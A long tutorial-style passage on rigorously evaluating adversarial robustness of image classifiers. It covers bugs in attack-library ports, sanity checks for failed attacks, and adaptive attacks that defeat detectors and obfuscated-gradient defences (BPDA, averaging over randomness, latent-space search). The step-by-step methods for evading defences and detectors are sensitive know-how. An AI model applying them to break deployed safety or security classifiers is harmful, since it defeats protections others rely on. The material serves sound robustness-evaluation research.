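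ART's port used 476 forward and 1,523 backward passes per image on C5, while Foolbox's used 771 of each. Outside the benchmark, extra passes only make the attack slower. But ART's default limit is 100 iterations, far too few to need 1,523 backward passes, so the benchmark must have raised it. A tester who uses ART's defaults would run a much shorter attack than the one in the table.

#### Returning the last image

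During a search, the image's label often changes back and forth many times. In the linear example, the search might find a successful image at a distance of 0.401 but finish at 0.399, where the image has its original label again. A program that returns only the final image would report a failure. Cinà and colleagues note that many attack implementations return only the final image.

An implementation's failure to keep the closest adversarial example it finds can't explain the scores above, because AttackBench keeps that example itself. The scores may therefore overstate how well some implementations work when a tester runs the library directly. Torchattacks' Carlini-Wagner port does keep the closest example.

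When that port finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image at a distance of zero, whereas Carlini's L2 code returns a grey image. Including the port's failures in the average distance therefore makes a model look less robust.

#### Errors in the Torchattacks loss and pixel conversion

Torchattacks' code has two further problems that produce no error message. One is in how it finds the highest logit among the other classes. It multiplies the correct class's logit by zero and takes the maximum, which works only if at least one of the other logits is positive. Otherwise the maximum is the zero that replaced the correct class's logit.

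The handwritten 7 has logits of 4 for "7", 2 for "1" and 0 for the other digits. Subtracting 3 from each gives 1, −1 and −3 and leaves every probability unchanged. The correct class still leads by 2, but the port computes a lead of 1. The port removes the penalty once the logit for "7" falls to 0, even if the logit for "1" is still −1 and the model still predicts "7".

If every logit is negative, the port computes a lead of zero from the start, and an untargeted attack leaves the input unchanged. This affects any model that ends in a log-softmax layer, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. Such a model would appear robust on every input it classifies correctly. Properly excluding the correct class from the maximum, for example by first subtracting a very large number from its logit, avoids the error.

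Torchattacks' port also leaves out the slight shrinking of the pixel range that Carlini's code applies and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox keeps. Fully black and fully white pixels therefore start at an infinite w, where the gradient is exactly zero, and can never change. On MNIST, where most of each image is pure black, the port can alter little except the digit's strokes. AttackBench used only colour photographs, which contain fewer such pixels, so its scores probably understate this problem.

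### The same problem in other attacks

Cinà and colleagues' main example of a port that performs worse than the original is Auto-PGD. Under L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, the original code had an average optimality of 90.9% on the CIFAR-10 models, compared with about 26% for ART's port. They attribute the gap to the number of random starts, which is five by default in ART and one in the original.

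Running 100 iterations at each of ten budgets uses 2,000 passes. With five starts, one failed budget can use 1,000, so the attack may run out of passes after only two budgets. But five starts make an attack stronger when a tester has a single budget and enough time, so the low score mainly shows that ART's default doesn't suit this benchmark.

The comparison also mixes two algorithms. The 90.9% comes from a later variant designed for L1 distance, while Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) links its port to the earlier, general paper. The L2 results are a fairer test. ART's port scored 95.8% on the undefended model, close to the original's 97.9%, but only 54.3% on C5, where the original scored 96.0%. The first start probably succeeds more often on the undefended model, so the extra starts use up fewer passes.

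A port can evidently be right for one distance and wrong for another, as with Foolbox's port of the fast minimum-norm attack. Under L1 distance, its optimality equals the original's on all five CIFAR-10 models, after rounding to whole percentages. Under L2 distance, its optimality on C5 is 48.0%, compared with 96.4% for the original, although both succeed on every image.

Adversarial Library's L2 Carlini-Wagner port is among the best, but its L-infinity port scored only 0.6% on C3, with a success rate of 100%. Almost all of its adversarial examples must have been farther from the original images than the best attack needed even for the hardest image. ART's L-infinity port scored 61.7% on C3 but succeeded on only 63.4% of images for C4. Neither L-infinity port is a good substitute for a strong L-infinity attack.

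A port sometimes outperforms the original. On ImageNet, Adversarial Library's Auto-PGD scored 95.9% under L2 distance, while the original code scored 36.2%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and the port used a difference of logits divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. A port that matches its reference implementation is therefore faithful, but it may still be a weak attack.

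Cinà and colleagues also found errors that crash the program. Foolbox's L0 version of the fast minimum-norm attack could read outside an array, and Torchattacks' DeepFool could fail on a whole batch because of one label. The original code of the Brendel and Bethge attack, which follows the boundary between two labels, crashed unless every image in the batch started out misclassified. These crashes waste time, but they are less dangerous than errors that only weaken an attack, because the tester notices them and they rarely lead to a false claim.

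### How far the ranking can be trusted

AttackBench measures how well an implementation performs with mostly default settings and 2,000 passes, whereas the original Carlini-Wagner defaults allow 180,000. A bad score alone doesn't show whether a port would do much better with more passes or has a bug in its loss that might keep it from improving.

The L2 results also don't include Carlini and Wagner's own code, so they show that the five ports disagree but not which one is closest to the original. All the attacks are untargeted, so an error that affects only targeted attacks would go unnoticed.

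The authors also have an interest in the outcome. Rony and Ben Ayed wrote Adversarial Library, which supplies many of the top-ranked implementations, and they helped invent the attack that leads the L2 ranking. Other members of the team helped invent the leading L0 attack. This doesn't invalidate the results, because the code is public and anyone can check an adversarial example. Foolbox, which other people wrote, also did well. But the authors may have found it easier to get the best results from their own code, so an independent replication would be valuable.

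*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) is a short follow-up that restates the results without new measurements. It puts more weight on the practical danger that someone may certify a model with a faulty test, because libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code. It connects this danger to the European Union's AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. The paper describes the benchmark as covering 102 attacks, but it covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks.

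The follow-up also points to an online leaderboard that accepts new attacks. Contributors submit a file with the distances for each image, and AttackBench recalculates every score without rerunning the older attacks, so the ranking is easy to keep current. A score can fall when somebody adds a better attack, so anyone who cites a score should give the date.

### Checking a port before using it

A tester can find most of the problems described above in an afternoon, before the port has produced any results that matter.

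1. **Read the code.** Look for how it chooses c, when it stops and what it returns after a failure. The comments often admit important changes, as those in the Perceptron Robustness Benchmark do about its rescaled distance term.

2. **Run it on a problem with a known answer.** For the two-pixel linear model, the attack should return a distance just above 0.4 with κ at 0, and just above 0.6 with κ at 1. Then subtract 100 from every logit and run it again. The result should stay the same, but Torchattacks' port would stop moving. A third run with a black pixel that needs to become brighter shows whether the port can change pixels at the edge of the range.

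3. **Reproduce a published result.** On Carlini and Wagner's own network designs, with random target labels, the L2 attack should succeed on every image, at a mean distance of about 1.76 on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. A newly trained network will give slightly different distances, so a gap of a few per cent is no cause for concern. A mean twice as large is.

4. **Compare individual images with the original code.** This requires the same network in both programs and an old TensorFlow environment, but it removes differences caused by training. Check first that both copies of the network give the same logits. If the port's distances are longer on most images, it is weaker. If they are longer on only a few, the two searches may have settled in different local minima.

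5. **Repeat the comparison on a defended model.** ART's port succeeded on 99.5% of images for the undefended C1 and only 61.2% for C5. A check on an undefended model alone would have missed the problem. The check should also use the same distance as the planned test, as Foolbox's fast minimum-norm attack shows.

6. **Increase the iterations and search steps.** If doubling them makes the distances much shorter, the original settings were too low. If the distances barely change but another port finds much shorter ones, the cause is more likely to be an error or an unsuitable setting elsewhere.

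When two ports pass these checks but give different results, the tester can run both and keep the closer adversarial example for each image. If one port finds distances of 0.3 and 0.9 for two images and the other finds 0.5 and 0.6, the combined result is 0.3 and 0.6, which is better than either port's result alone.

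## Checking whether a failed attack means a robust model

A correctly implemented attack can fail against a particular defence either because the model is robust or because the defence has disrupted the attack's search, and the success rate alone doesn't show which. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide to evaluations describes sanity checks for this situation. Each check tests a property that a working attack must have on any model, so a deviation points to a fault in the attack.

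### Five checks on the results

#### With no limit on distance, every attack must succeed

An attacker with no limit on how much they change an image can replace it with a picture of something else, so an adversarial example always exists and the success rate should be 100%. A finite limit can also be large enough. For example, an L-infinity distance of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image into the flat grey image from the first section. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label is below 9.

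The Carlini-Wagner attacks never limit the distance, so every run includes this check. If a run finds no adversarial example for an image, the attack has failed. A median L2 distance above 9 in an untargeted attack on MNIST is also a sign that something is wrong.

#### Success must not fall as the budget or the iterations grow

Every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255, so a larger budget can't remove an adversarial example. If an attack's success rate falls as the budget grows, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports such a fall for Auto-PGD on one network that reads voting ballots. Two other networks gave zero gradients, which the paper attributes to the limits of floating-point arithmetic, much as in distilled networks.

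A minimum-norm attack can't fail the budget check, because its accuracy curve comes from sorting one list of distances. Testers can also accidentally make the check impossible to fail. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of a quantum attention model, requires four checks before any claim of robustness, and all 50 of its results pass. One check requires the attack's loss to grow with the budget, but the curve it examines keeps the best result from all smaller budgets, so it can never fall. The paper also reports separate runs at each budget, and in 5 of 40 distinct cases the loss fell as the budget grew. Carrying results over is right for the final accuracy figure, but the check needs the separate runs.

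More iterations should raise the success rate until it levels off, so the doubling test described above for ports is useful here too. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, although one case needed a million. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) proposes a new defence and treats the steady fall in the defence's accuracy between 10 and 100 steps as evidence of useful gradients. That is reasonable, but if accuracy is still falling at 100 steps, the attack hasn't converged and the reported accuracy is too high.

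#### Iterative attacks must beat single-step ones

An iterative attack can take the same first step as the fast gradient sign method and then improve on it. If it does worse, the step size may be too large, or the program may be discarding good results. Models often resist a one-step attack but not an iterative one. Carlini explains in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* that a network can learn to make the gradient point the wrong way close to the image while changing nothing farther out.

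Plotting the loss for a single image helps find the cause. The loss should improve on most steps, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) studies such curves together with the alignment of gradients and the number of steps before the model errs. It finds the three measures informative when read together, but warns against relying on any one alone.

#### White-box attacks must beat black-box ones

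A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and also has the gradients. If a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, the defence is probably masking its gradients. The tester should compare results image by image and investigate the images on which only the black-box attack succeeds, because there can be many of these even when the two attacks have the same average success rate.

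A model can pass this check just because the black-box attack is weak. Some black-box attacks need more than 100,000 queries per image, and Carlini and colleagues note that randomised models often defeat them. The defence in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* is randomised. Its accuracy was 81.81% under Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, and 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack that uses gradients. The paper presents the lower accuracy under the gradient-based attack as the result to expect when gradients are informative, but the randomness may have stopped Square Attack from working.

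#### Random noise must not beat the attack

The last check is to try 10,000 or more random perturbations of each image within the budget. If random noise produces an adversarial example for an image on which the attack failed, the attack needs improvement.

Withstanding random changes is weak evidence of robustness, because their effects mostly cancel out. In the linear example from the first section, moving 784 pixels by 0.1 in the worst direction shifted the gap between two logits by 3.9. If every weight has size 0.05, moving each pixel by 0.1 in a random direction typically shifts the gap by only 0.1 × 0.05 × √784, or 0.14.

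#### SABRE, a defence that failed several checks

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines SABRE, a defence that processes each image before classifying it. SABRE's published accuracy was about 93% at an L-infinity distance of 0.5, which is impossible. On a speech dataset, its accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. In another comparison, a 100-step attack was less effective than a one-step attack.

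SABRE's evaluation code had replaced the gradient of the processing step with a rough estimate, although the real gradient was available. Carlini removed the estimate by changing one line, and accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 fell to 0% after 100 iterations. The code then went through three revisions. Against the last version, projected gradient descent raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini stepped in the opposite direction, which reduced accuracy to 4%.

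### Indicators of failure during the attack

These checks can reveal a fault without showing where it is. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) examine gradient-based attacks as they run and link each of six indicators to a failure and a fix.

| Indicator | When it fires | Failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | A non-differentiable layer or numerical instability | Substitute a usable gradient for the faulty part |
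| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more between nearly identical images | Randomness or a jagged loss | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The final image fails but an earlier one worked | A programming error | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps brought at least 1% of the total improvement | The attack stopped too early | More iterations or larger steps |
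| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | The attack ignores part of the defence | Include every part in the loss |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails with no limit on distance | The search is stuck in a poor local minimum | Change the loss |

For unstable predictions, the tester computes the loss L₀ at the image and L₁ to L₁₀₀ at 100 random points within about 0.001 of it:

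V = min( average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀| , 1 )

The indicator fires when V reaches 0.1. V averaged 0.41 and 1.00 on two defences with noisy losses, and below 0.04 on the other models, so the exact threshold hardly matters. The rule for incomplete optimisation is cruder. In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole run, so that indicator fires whenever the loss improved at all.

Pintor and colleagues compute the first two indicators on ten images before running the full attack, which would be pointless if the gradients were useless. They check the next three afterwards, and the last one only if the attack still fails for no visible reason. They tested seven defences this way, using 100 images for each.

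| Defence | Main indicators on the original attack | Accuracy before repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
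| Ensemble diversity | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (a detector) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (a detector) | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

(The paper gives the MNIST budget for distillation as 0.5 in one place and 0.3 in another. At 0.5, the original 95% would have failed the first sanity check.)

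No indicator fired on an undefended network, which had 0% accuracy under attack, or on an adversarially trained one, which had 48%. Two controls are too few to show how often the indicators give false alarms. On k-winners-take-all, two indicators still fired for the repaired attack, so the defence's true accuracy under attack may be lower than the measured 9%. Auto-PGD reduced that accuracy only to 28%, so in this case finding the fault helped more than switching to a stronger general attack.

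Silent success is the last-image error described in the previous section. Pintor and colleagues found it in the projected gradient descent code of CleverHans 4.0.0, Foolbox 3.3.3, Torchattacks 3.2.6 and Adversarial Robustness Toolbox 1.11.0. In the original attack on k-winners-take-all, the error hid adversarial examples for 23% of the images.

Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six recent defences with good reputations. Without a distance limit, the attack failed on at least two of ten images for every model, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. The failures show that the attack is imperfect, but not that the published accuracies are far off, because a search without a limit may get stuck a long way from the original image, in places that a search limited to 8/255 never reaches. Nobody repaired these six attacks in the study, so the size of any error is unknown.

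### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators detect only known faults. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, take a more direct approach and run the attack on a model that certainly has an adversarial example. They build a new model for each test image:

1. Draw random images from inside the allowed region around the original, usually 999 of them, and one from its edge.
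2. Run them all through the defended network and record the output of the second-to-last layer.
3. Train a new final layer that gives the original and the inner images one label and the edge image another. Skip the test image if no layer separates them perfectly.
4. Attack this two-class model with the same code and settings as the real one.

The edge image lies within the budget and has the wrong label, so a good attack should find it or another like it. Only the last layer is changed, so whatever disrupts the attack on the real model will probably disrupt it here too. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits have the usual range. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

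A pass means little if the task is too easy, so the tester also tries random points and records how often they succeed. Adding inner images or moving the boundary between the two labels closer to the planted example makes the task harder. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack passes. Because this gives the tester many ways to reach a pass, any report of the score should include the random success rate. A score of 0.97 is good evidence if random points succeed 5% of the time, but almost no evidence if they succeed 90% of the time.

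#### Eleven failures in thirteen evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original attacks on 13 published defences, all with L-infinity budgets on CIFAR-10, and 11 of the attacks failed the test. The attack on one defence that nobody had yet broken scored 0.04. Its code let the statistics in the batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, keep updating, so the model changed during the attack. Freezing those statistics and raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 1.0 and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

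Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved images away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test misses this error because its two-class models classify every original image correctly, which makes the predicted and correct labels the same. In the other, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the task hard enough to reveal the flaw.

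All 13 evaluations turned out to be flawed, and the test caught 11 of them. This shows how well the test detects flawed evaluations, but not how common they are. It is less clear how often the test rejects a good attack. Four of the improved attacks scored below 0.95 even though they had already broken their defences. A low score therefore means that a better attack probably exists, but the current attack may still break the defence.

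#### Defences that reject suspicious images

Some defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. For these defences, Zimmermann and colleagues plant an example that the detector accepts. They also run the test with the detector's decision reversed, because an attack that ignores the detector might pass the first version by luck. The original attack on one such defence scored 0.26 and 0.63 on these tests. A new attack that targeted both parts scored 0.99 and reduced the robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

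*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses gradients to study the same conflict. For 1,000 images that already fooled the classifier, it compares the direction that strengthens the wrong answer with the direction that lowers one of the detector's two scores. The cosine between the two directions had a median of −0.76 and was negative for 99.8% of the images, so a small step towards one goal usually works against the other. This helps explain why an attack on both parts might stall, but it doesn't show that no image can fool both.

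The test needs adapting for models that don't end in a linear layer, and for some designs this may be impossible. The published settings are for L-infinity, so to check a Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, a tester would have to draw the points from an L2 ball and set the difficulty again.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a defended CIFAR-10 model has 90% accuracy on clean images, and its designers report 62% robust accuracy at 8/255, using 40 steps of projected gradient descent with cross-entropy. A tester runs the checks on 1,000 images and gets the first column of accuracies below. The other columns show the same tests after two repairs. All the numbers are invented.

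| Test | Original attack | After first repair | After second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 8/255 | 58% | 58% | 44% |
| Projected gradient descent, 40 steps, 8/255 | 62% | 47% | 21% |
| The same, 400 steps | 62% | 47% | 18% |
| The same, 800 steps | 62% | 47% | 18% |
| 400 steps, 16/255 | 61% | 39% | 4% |
| 400 steps, no limit | 34% | 28% | 0% |
| Transfer from an undefended model, 8/255 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
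| Random noise, 8/255 | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The original attack seems to have converged, because 800 steps do no better than 40. But it fails with no distance limit, and both the single-step attack and the transfer attack beat it. The tester picks two images that the attack failed on and records how far the correct class leads the next one, in logits:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
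| Image A | 22 | −1 | 9 | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| Image B | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Image A is misclassified after the first step and classified correctly again after the second. The step size is 8/255, the same as the perturbation budget, so many pixels jump back and forth between their original values and the edge of the allowed region. The program returns only the final image, so after an even number of steps it discards the successful attack and returns an image the model classifies correctly. The tester reduces the step size to 1/255 and saves any misclassified image found along the way, and the model's accuracy under attack falls to 47%.

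The transfer attack still does better, which points to a second fault. The attack being tested never changes image B because the image's logit lead of 120 saturates the softmax, as in the distilled networks, and makes the gradient exactly zero. The tester finds 280 images like this, the same 28% that survive with no distance limit. Replacing cross-entropy with the difference of logits gives them usable gradients.

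The attack now passes all five checks and leaves 180 images (18%) correctly classified. Comparing results image by image shows that the transfer attack fools the model on five of these, so the final figure is 17.5% and the claim of 62% is wrong. The model may be robust on the remaining 175 images, or a better attack might fool it.

### What passing every check leaves unproved

Athalye and colleagues' 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients listed five warning signs that closely match the checks above. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence wasn't masking gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) offers a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add. Popovic and colleagues cite tests by the defence's designers in which it showed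 none of the five signs.

After training on 100 ImageNet classes, the defence was 60.60% accurate with noise in its weights and 50.94% accurate without it, under ten steps of projected gradient descent at a budget of 4/255. Averaging 25 gradients at each step to cancel out the noise lowered accuracy to 44.50%. The noise had therefore made the network less robust, although it seemed to help under the first attack. The indicator for unstable predictions might have detected this, since the same image can give a different loss each time.

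That indicator is based on a kind of failure somebody had already seen, and a new defence may fail in a new way. Carlini and colleagues say their list is neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that some of the strongest defences don't meet every item. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds no single procedure that handles masking in deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems. It notes that evaluation code has computed the wrong gradients for defences that clean images with a diffusion model.

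To find uncatalogued faults, the tester has to study the defence itself. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes this process for thirteen defences. Each defence's paper and code were read for reasons it might still be vulnerable before an attack was chosen.

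## Adapting the attack to the defence

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a distance plus c times f, where f depends only on the classifier's logits. Some defences act on something other than the logits. A detector, for example, rejects images that look suspicious, whatever label the classifier gives them. An attack that ignores the detector can minimise its objective perfectly and still fail, because the closest misclassified image may be one that the detector rejects. More iterations or a better port of the code would only find that image more precisely. An adaptive attack changes the objective to account for the defence.

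### Adding a detector to the objective

In the two-pixel example from the earlier sections, the correct class leads by 2, and the closest adversarial example changes the pixels by −0.24 and −0.32. A defence could add a detector that computes a score R and rejects the image if R is above zero. In this example, R is −0.5 for the original image and rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 the second pixel darkens. The closest adversarial example then scores 0.14, so the detector rejects it. Setting κ to 1 raises the score to 0.46, because the pixel changes grow to −0.36 and −0.48.

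The attacker can add a penalty for the detector that works in the same way as f:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · ( f(x + δ) + max(R(x + δ), 0) )

The search now darkens the second pixel by only 0.25, where R is zero, and compensates by darkening the first pixel by 0.333. The resulting image gets past both the classifier and the detector at a distance of 0.417 instead of 0.4. This detector catches everything the ordinary attack finds, yet an attacker who knows about it needs a distance only 4% larger. The smallest c that works also rises, from 0.16 to about 0.22.

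### Ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first ran their ordinary L2 attack, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. They then wrote new loss functions for an attacker who knows the detector's parameters. When these attacks succeeded, they also tested whether the examples transferred to a detector whose parameters the attacker doesn't know.

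One of the detectors is a second neural network that outputs a score like R. Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single network that has one extra class, "adversarial". The classifier's own logits stay the same, and the extra class gets the logit

(R(x) + 1) · (the classifier's highest logit)

Suppose the handwritten 7 now has logits of 3.1 for "1" and 2.9 for "7", and R is 0.5. The extra class gets 1.5 × 3.1, or 4.65, so the target "1" is still 1.55 behind and the attack continues. Once R falls to −0.1, the extra logit is 2.79 and "1" has the highest logit. The tester can run the released attack code, unmodified, on this merged network. Multiplying by the highest logit keeps the extra logit on the same scale as the others, so one value of c can suit them all. The method works only if the highest logit is positive, because a negative one would reverse the effect of R.

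The table shows six of the detectors. The third column gives the share of the ordinary attack's examples that the defence stopped, and the last two give mean L2 distances.

| Defence | Dataset | Ordinary attack stopped | No defence | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Second network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
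| Density of similar training images | MNIST | No figure | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variation under dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Blurring the image first | MNIST | 80% | 2.05 | No increase |

A 98% detection rate therefore corresponded to an increase in distance of only about 10%. The 81% is also less impressive than it looks, because that detector rejected 28% of ordinary images.

Some detectors failed without any adaptation. One uses a statistical test to compare two sets of images, and it found no difference between natural images and adversarial examples even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A different detector worked on MNIST only because the pixels around the edge of a digit image are almost always black and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave those pixels unchanged. By Carlini and Wagner's count, five of the ten detectors added no robustness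 against an informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

#### What the confidence parameter can and can't do

Raising κ, the released attack's confidence setting, sometimes gets the attack past a defence it wasn't designed for. At a κ of 0, a small disturbance can restore the correct label, and blurring each image did so for 80% of the adversarial examples. Examples made with a higher κ were still misclassified after blurring, but they were about three times as far from the original images.

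Averaging each pixel with its neighbours is the same as adding a layer at the front of the network. Carlini and Wagner adapted their attack by including this layer in the network they attacked, and it then needed no extra distance. A tester who had only raised κ would have concluded that blurring triples the distance needed.

A higher κ is more useful when the attacker can't see the detector's parameters. For the detector that reads inner layers, ordinary adversarial examples made against one copy fooled a separately trained copy 84% of the time. High-confidence examples fooled it 98% of the time but were 28% farther from the original inputs.

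#### A first adaptive attack that failed

The dropout detector runs the network 30 times, randomly switching off some neurons each time, and rejects the image if the probabilities vary too much between runs. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the extra-class construction, using the amount of variation in place of R, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They traced the failure to computing the variation from probabilities, which made the loss change too much in size for any single c to work, as with cross-entropy in the second section.

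Carlini and Wagner's second attempt left out the detector's formula. They made several fixed copies of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and minimised the sum of f over all the copies. If every copy gives the target label, the randomised network will almost always give it too, so there is little variation to detect. This attack fooled the defence 98% of the time. It needed a mean distance of 3.68 on MNIST, where the changes start to become visible, and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, about five times the undefended figure. Carlini and Wagner call this defence the only one of the ten that they didn't completely break.

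If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could truthfully have reported that the detector caught 60% of the examples from an adaptive attack. In a paper, "adaptive" therefore means that somebody tried to take the defence into account, whether or not they succeeded.

The density detector rejects an image whose inner representation is unlike those of training images with the same label. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty on the negative logarithm of the density score, which became zero once the image scored better than half the training images. They ran the attack in two phases so that each could have its own c. The first phase found an ordinary adversarial example, and the second changed it until the detector accepted it.

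### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

A detector term is useful only if gradient descent can reduce it, and many defences leave no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for gradient masking that results from how a defence works. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The robustness claims held for the other two defences, which used forms of adversarial training.

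| Kind | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step with no usable derivative, or numerical instability | Use a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic | Randomness in the image or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | A very long chain of computations | Search over different variables |

#### Shattered gradients

The remedy for shattered gradients is called backward pass differentiable approximation. The network in the first section rounds every pixel, which makes the gradient zero. Rounding hardly changes the image, so the attacker can replace it with a function that returns its input unchanged, whose slope is 1. The program still rounds the pixels when it computes the scores, and uses the replacement only for the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using the replacement for both made the attack much weaker,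 or useless. The approximate gradient makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wrote a special attack for it and measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the sudden jumps with slopes and cut this to 0%. (Their printed formula gets the encoding back from the stand-in by rounding down, but it should round up.)

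The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under their own attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone. The encoding had weakened the training because the network learned to resist only the designers' weaker attack.

#### Stochastic gradients

If a defence randomly resizes each image or drops neurons, a gradient computed for one random draw may not work for the next. Expectation over transformation addresses this by averaging the gradients from several draws before each step. Against a defence that drops neurons at random, averaging over ten draws per step was enough to reduce accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

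The designers of the random resizing defence tested it against an attack on a small fixed set of resizings, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more resizings as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0%, counting it as successful on an image only if the network gave the wrong label in all ten trials.

#### Vanishing and exploding gradients

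Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network trained to turn a list of numbers into a picture of a digit. Before classifying an image, Defense-GAN runs many steps of gradient descent to find the closest picture the generator can produce. If an attacker computes the gradient through all those steps, it is too small or too large to use.

The attacker can search over z instead, much as the L2 attack searches over w to keep its pixels valid:

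minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · f(G(z))

Here G(z) is the image the generator produces from z. Every candidate is an output of the generator, so a perfect version of the defence would leave it unchanged. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples of this kind for every image, at less than 1.5 times the distance needed without the defence.

These examples did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search moved them to other pictures. Athalye and colleagues then used the stand-in technique, which reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%. They also used a stand-in to break PixelDefend, the other defence of this kind. The remedy in the last row of the table therefore solved an idealised problem and produced neither of these results.

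#### When adding the obvious term fails

One of the seven was a detector that measures how closely other images surround the input in the network's inner layers. Its designers had tried to evade it by adding its score to the Carlini-Wagner objective, and reported a 0% success rate. The score depends on the input's nearest neighbours, which change as the attack alters the input, so each gradient is soon out of date.

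Athalye and colleagues dropped the detector term and made high-confidence examples against the classifier alone, which worked better than including the detector in the attack. Within a budget of 0.015, these examples reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

By 2020 most designers had taken this advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. The study examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, representing different ideas. Most had been published with an adaptive evaluation, but the four researchers got past all thirteen using only known techniques.

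The researchers blame the way the defences' designers built their attacks. Some reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others made the attack too complicated. One detector's designers, for example, combined four loss terms and put a weight on only one of them. The researchers replaced this attack with a search along the straight line between the original image and a high-confidence adversarial example.

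#### The Odds are Odd

One of the thirteen, called The Odds are Odd, is a detector that relies on random noise. It measures how far the predicted class leads each other class, adds noise to the image many times, and measures the average lead again. It rejects the image if the lead falls too much:

fall = (lead without noise) − (average lead with noise)

Suppose the detector rejects any image whose lead falls by more than 3. For a natural image, the lead might go from 10 to 9, a fall of 1. An ordinary Carlini-Wagner example with κ = 0 lies just past the boundary, so its lead might go from 0.1 to −8, a fall of 8.1. Projected gradient descent pushes the wrong class as high as it can, so the lead might go from 40 to 25, a fall of 15. The detector catches both adversarial examples, the first because it is so close to the boundary and the second because it is so far past it.

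The designers had also averaged the attack's gradients over the noise, which is the right way to handle randomness. This made the wrong label more stable, but the attack still maximised that label's lead over the others, so the lead remained suspiciously large. The published detection rate was 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

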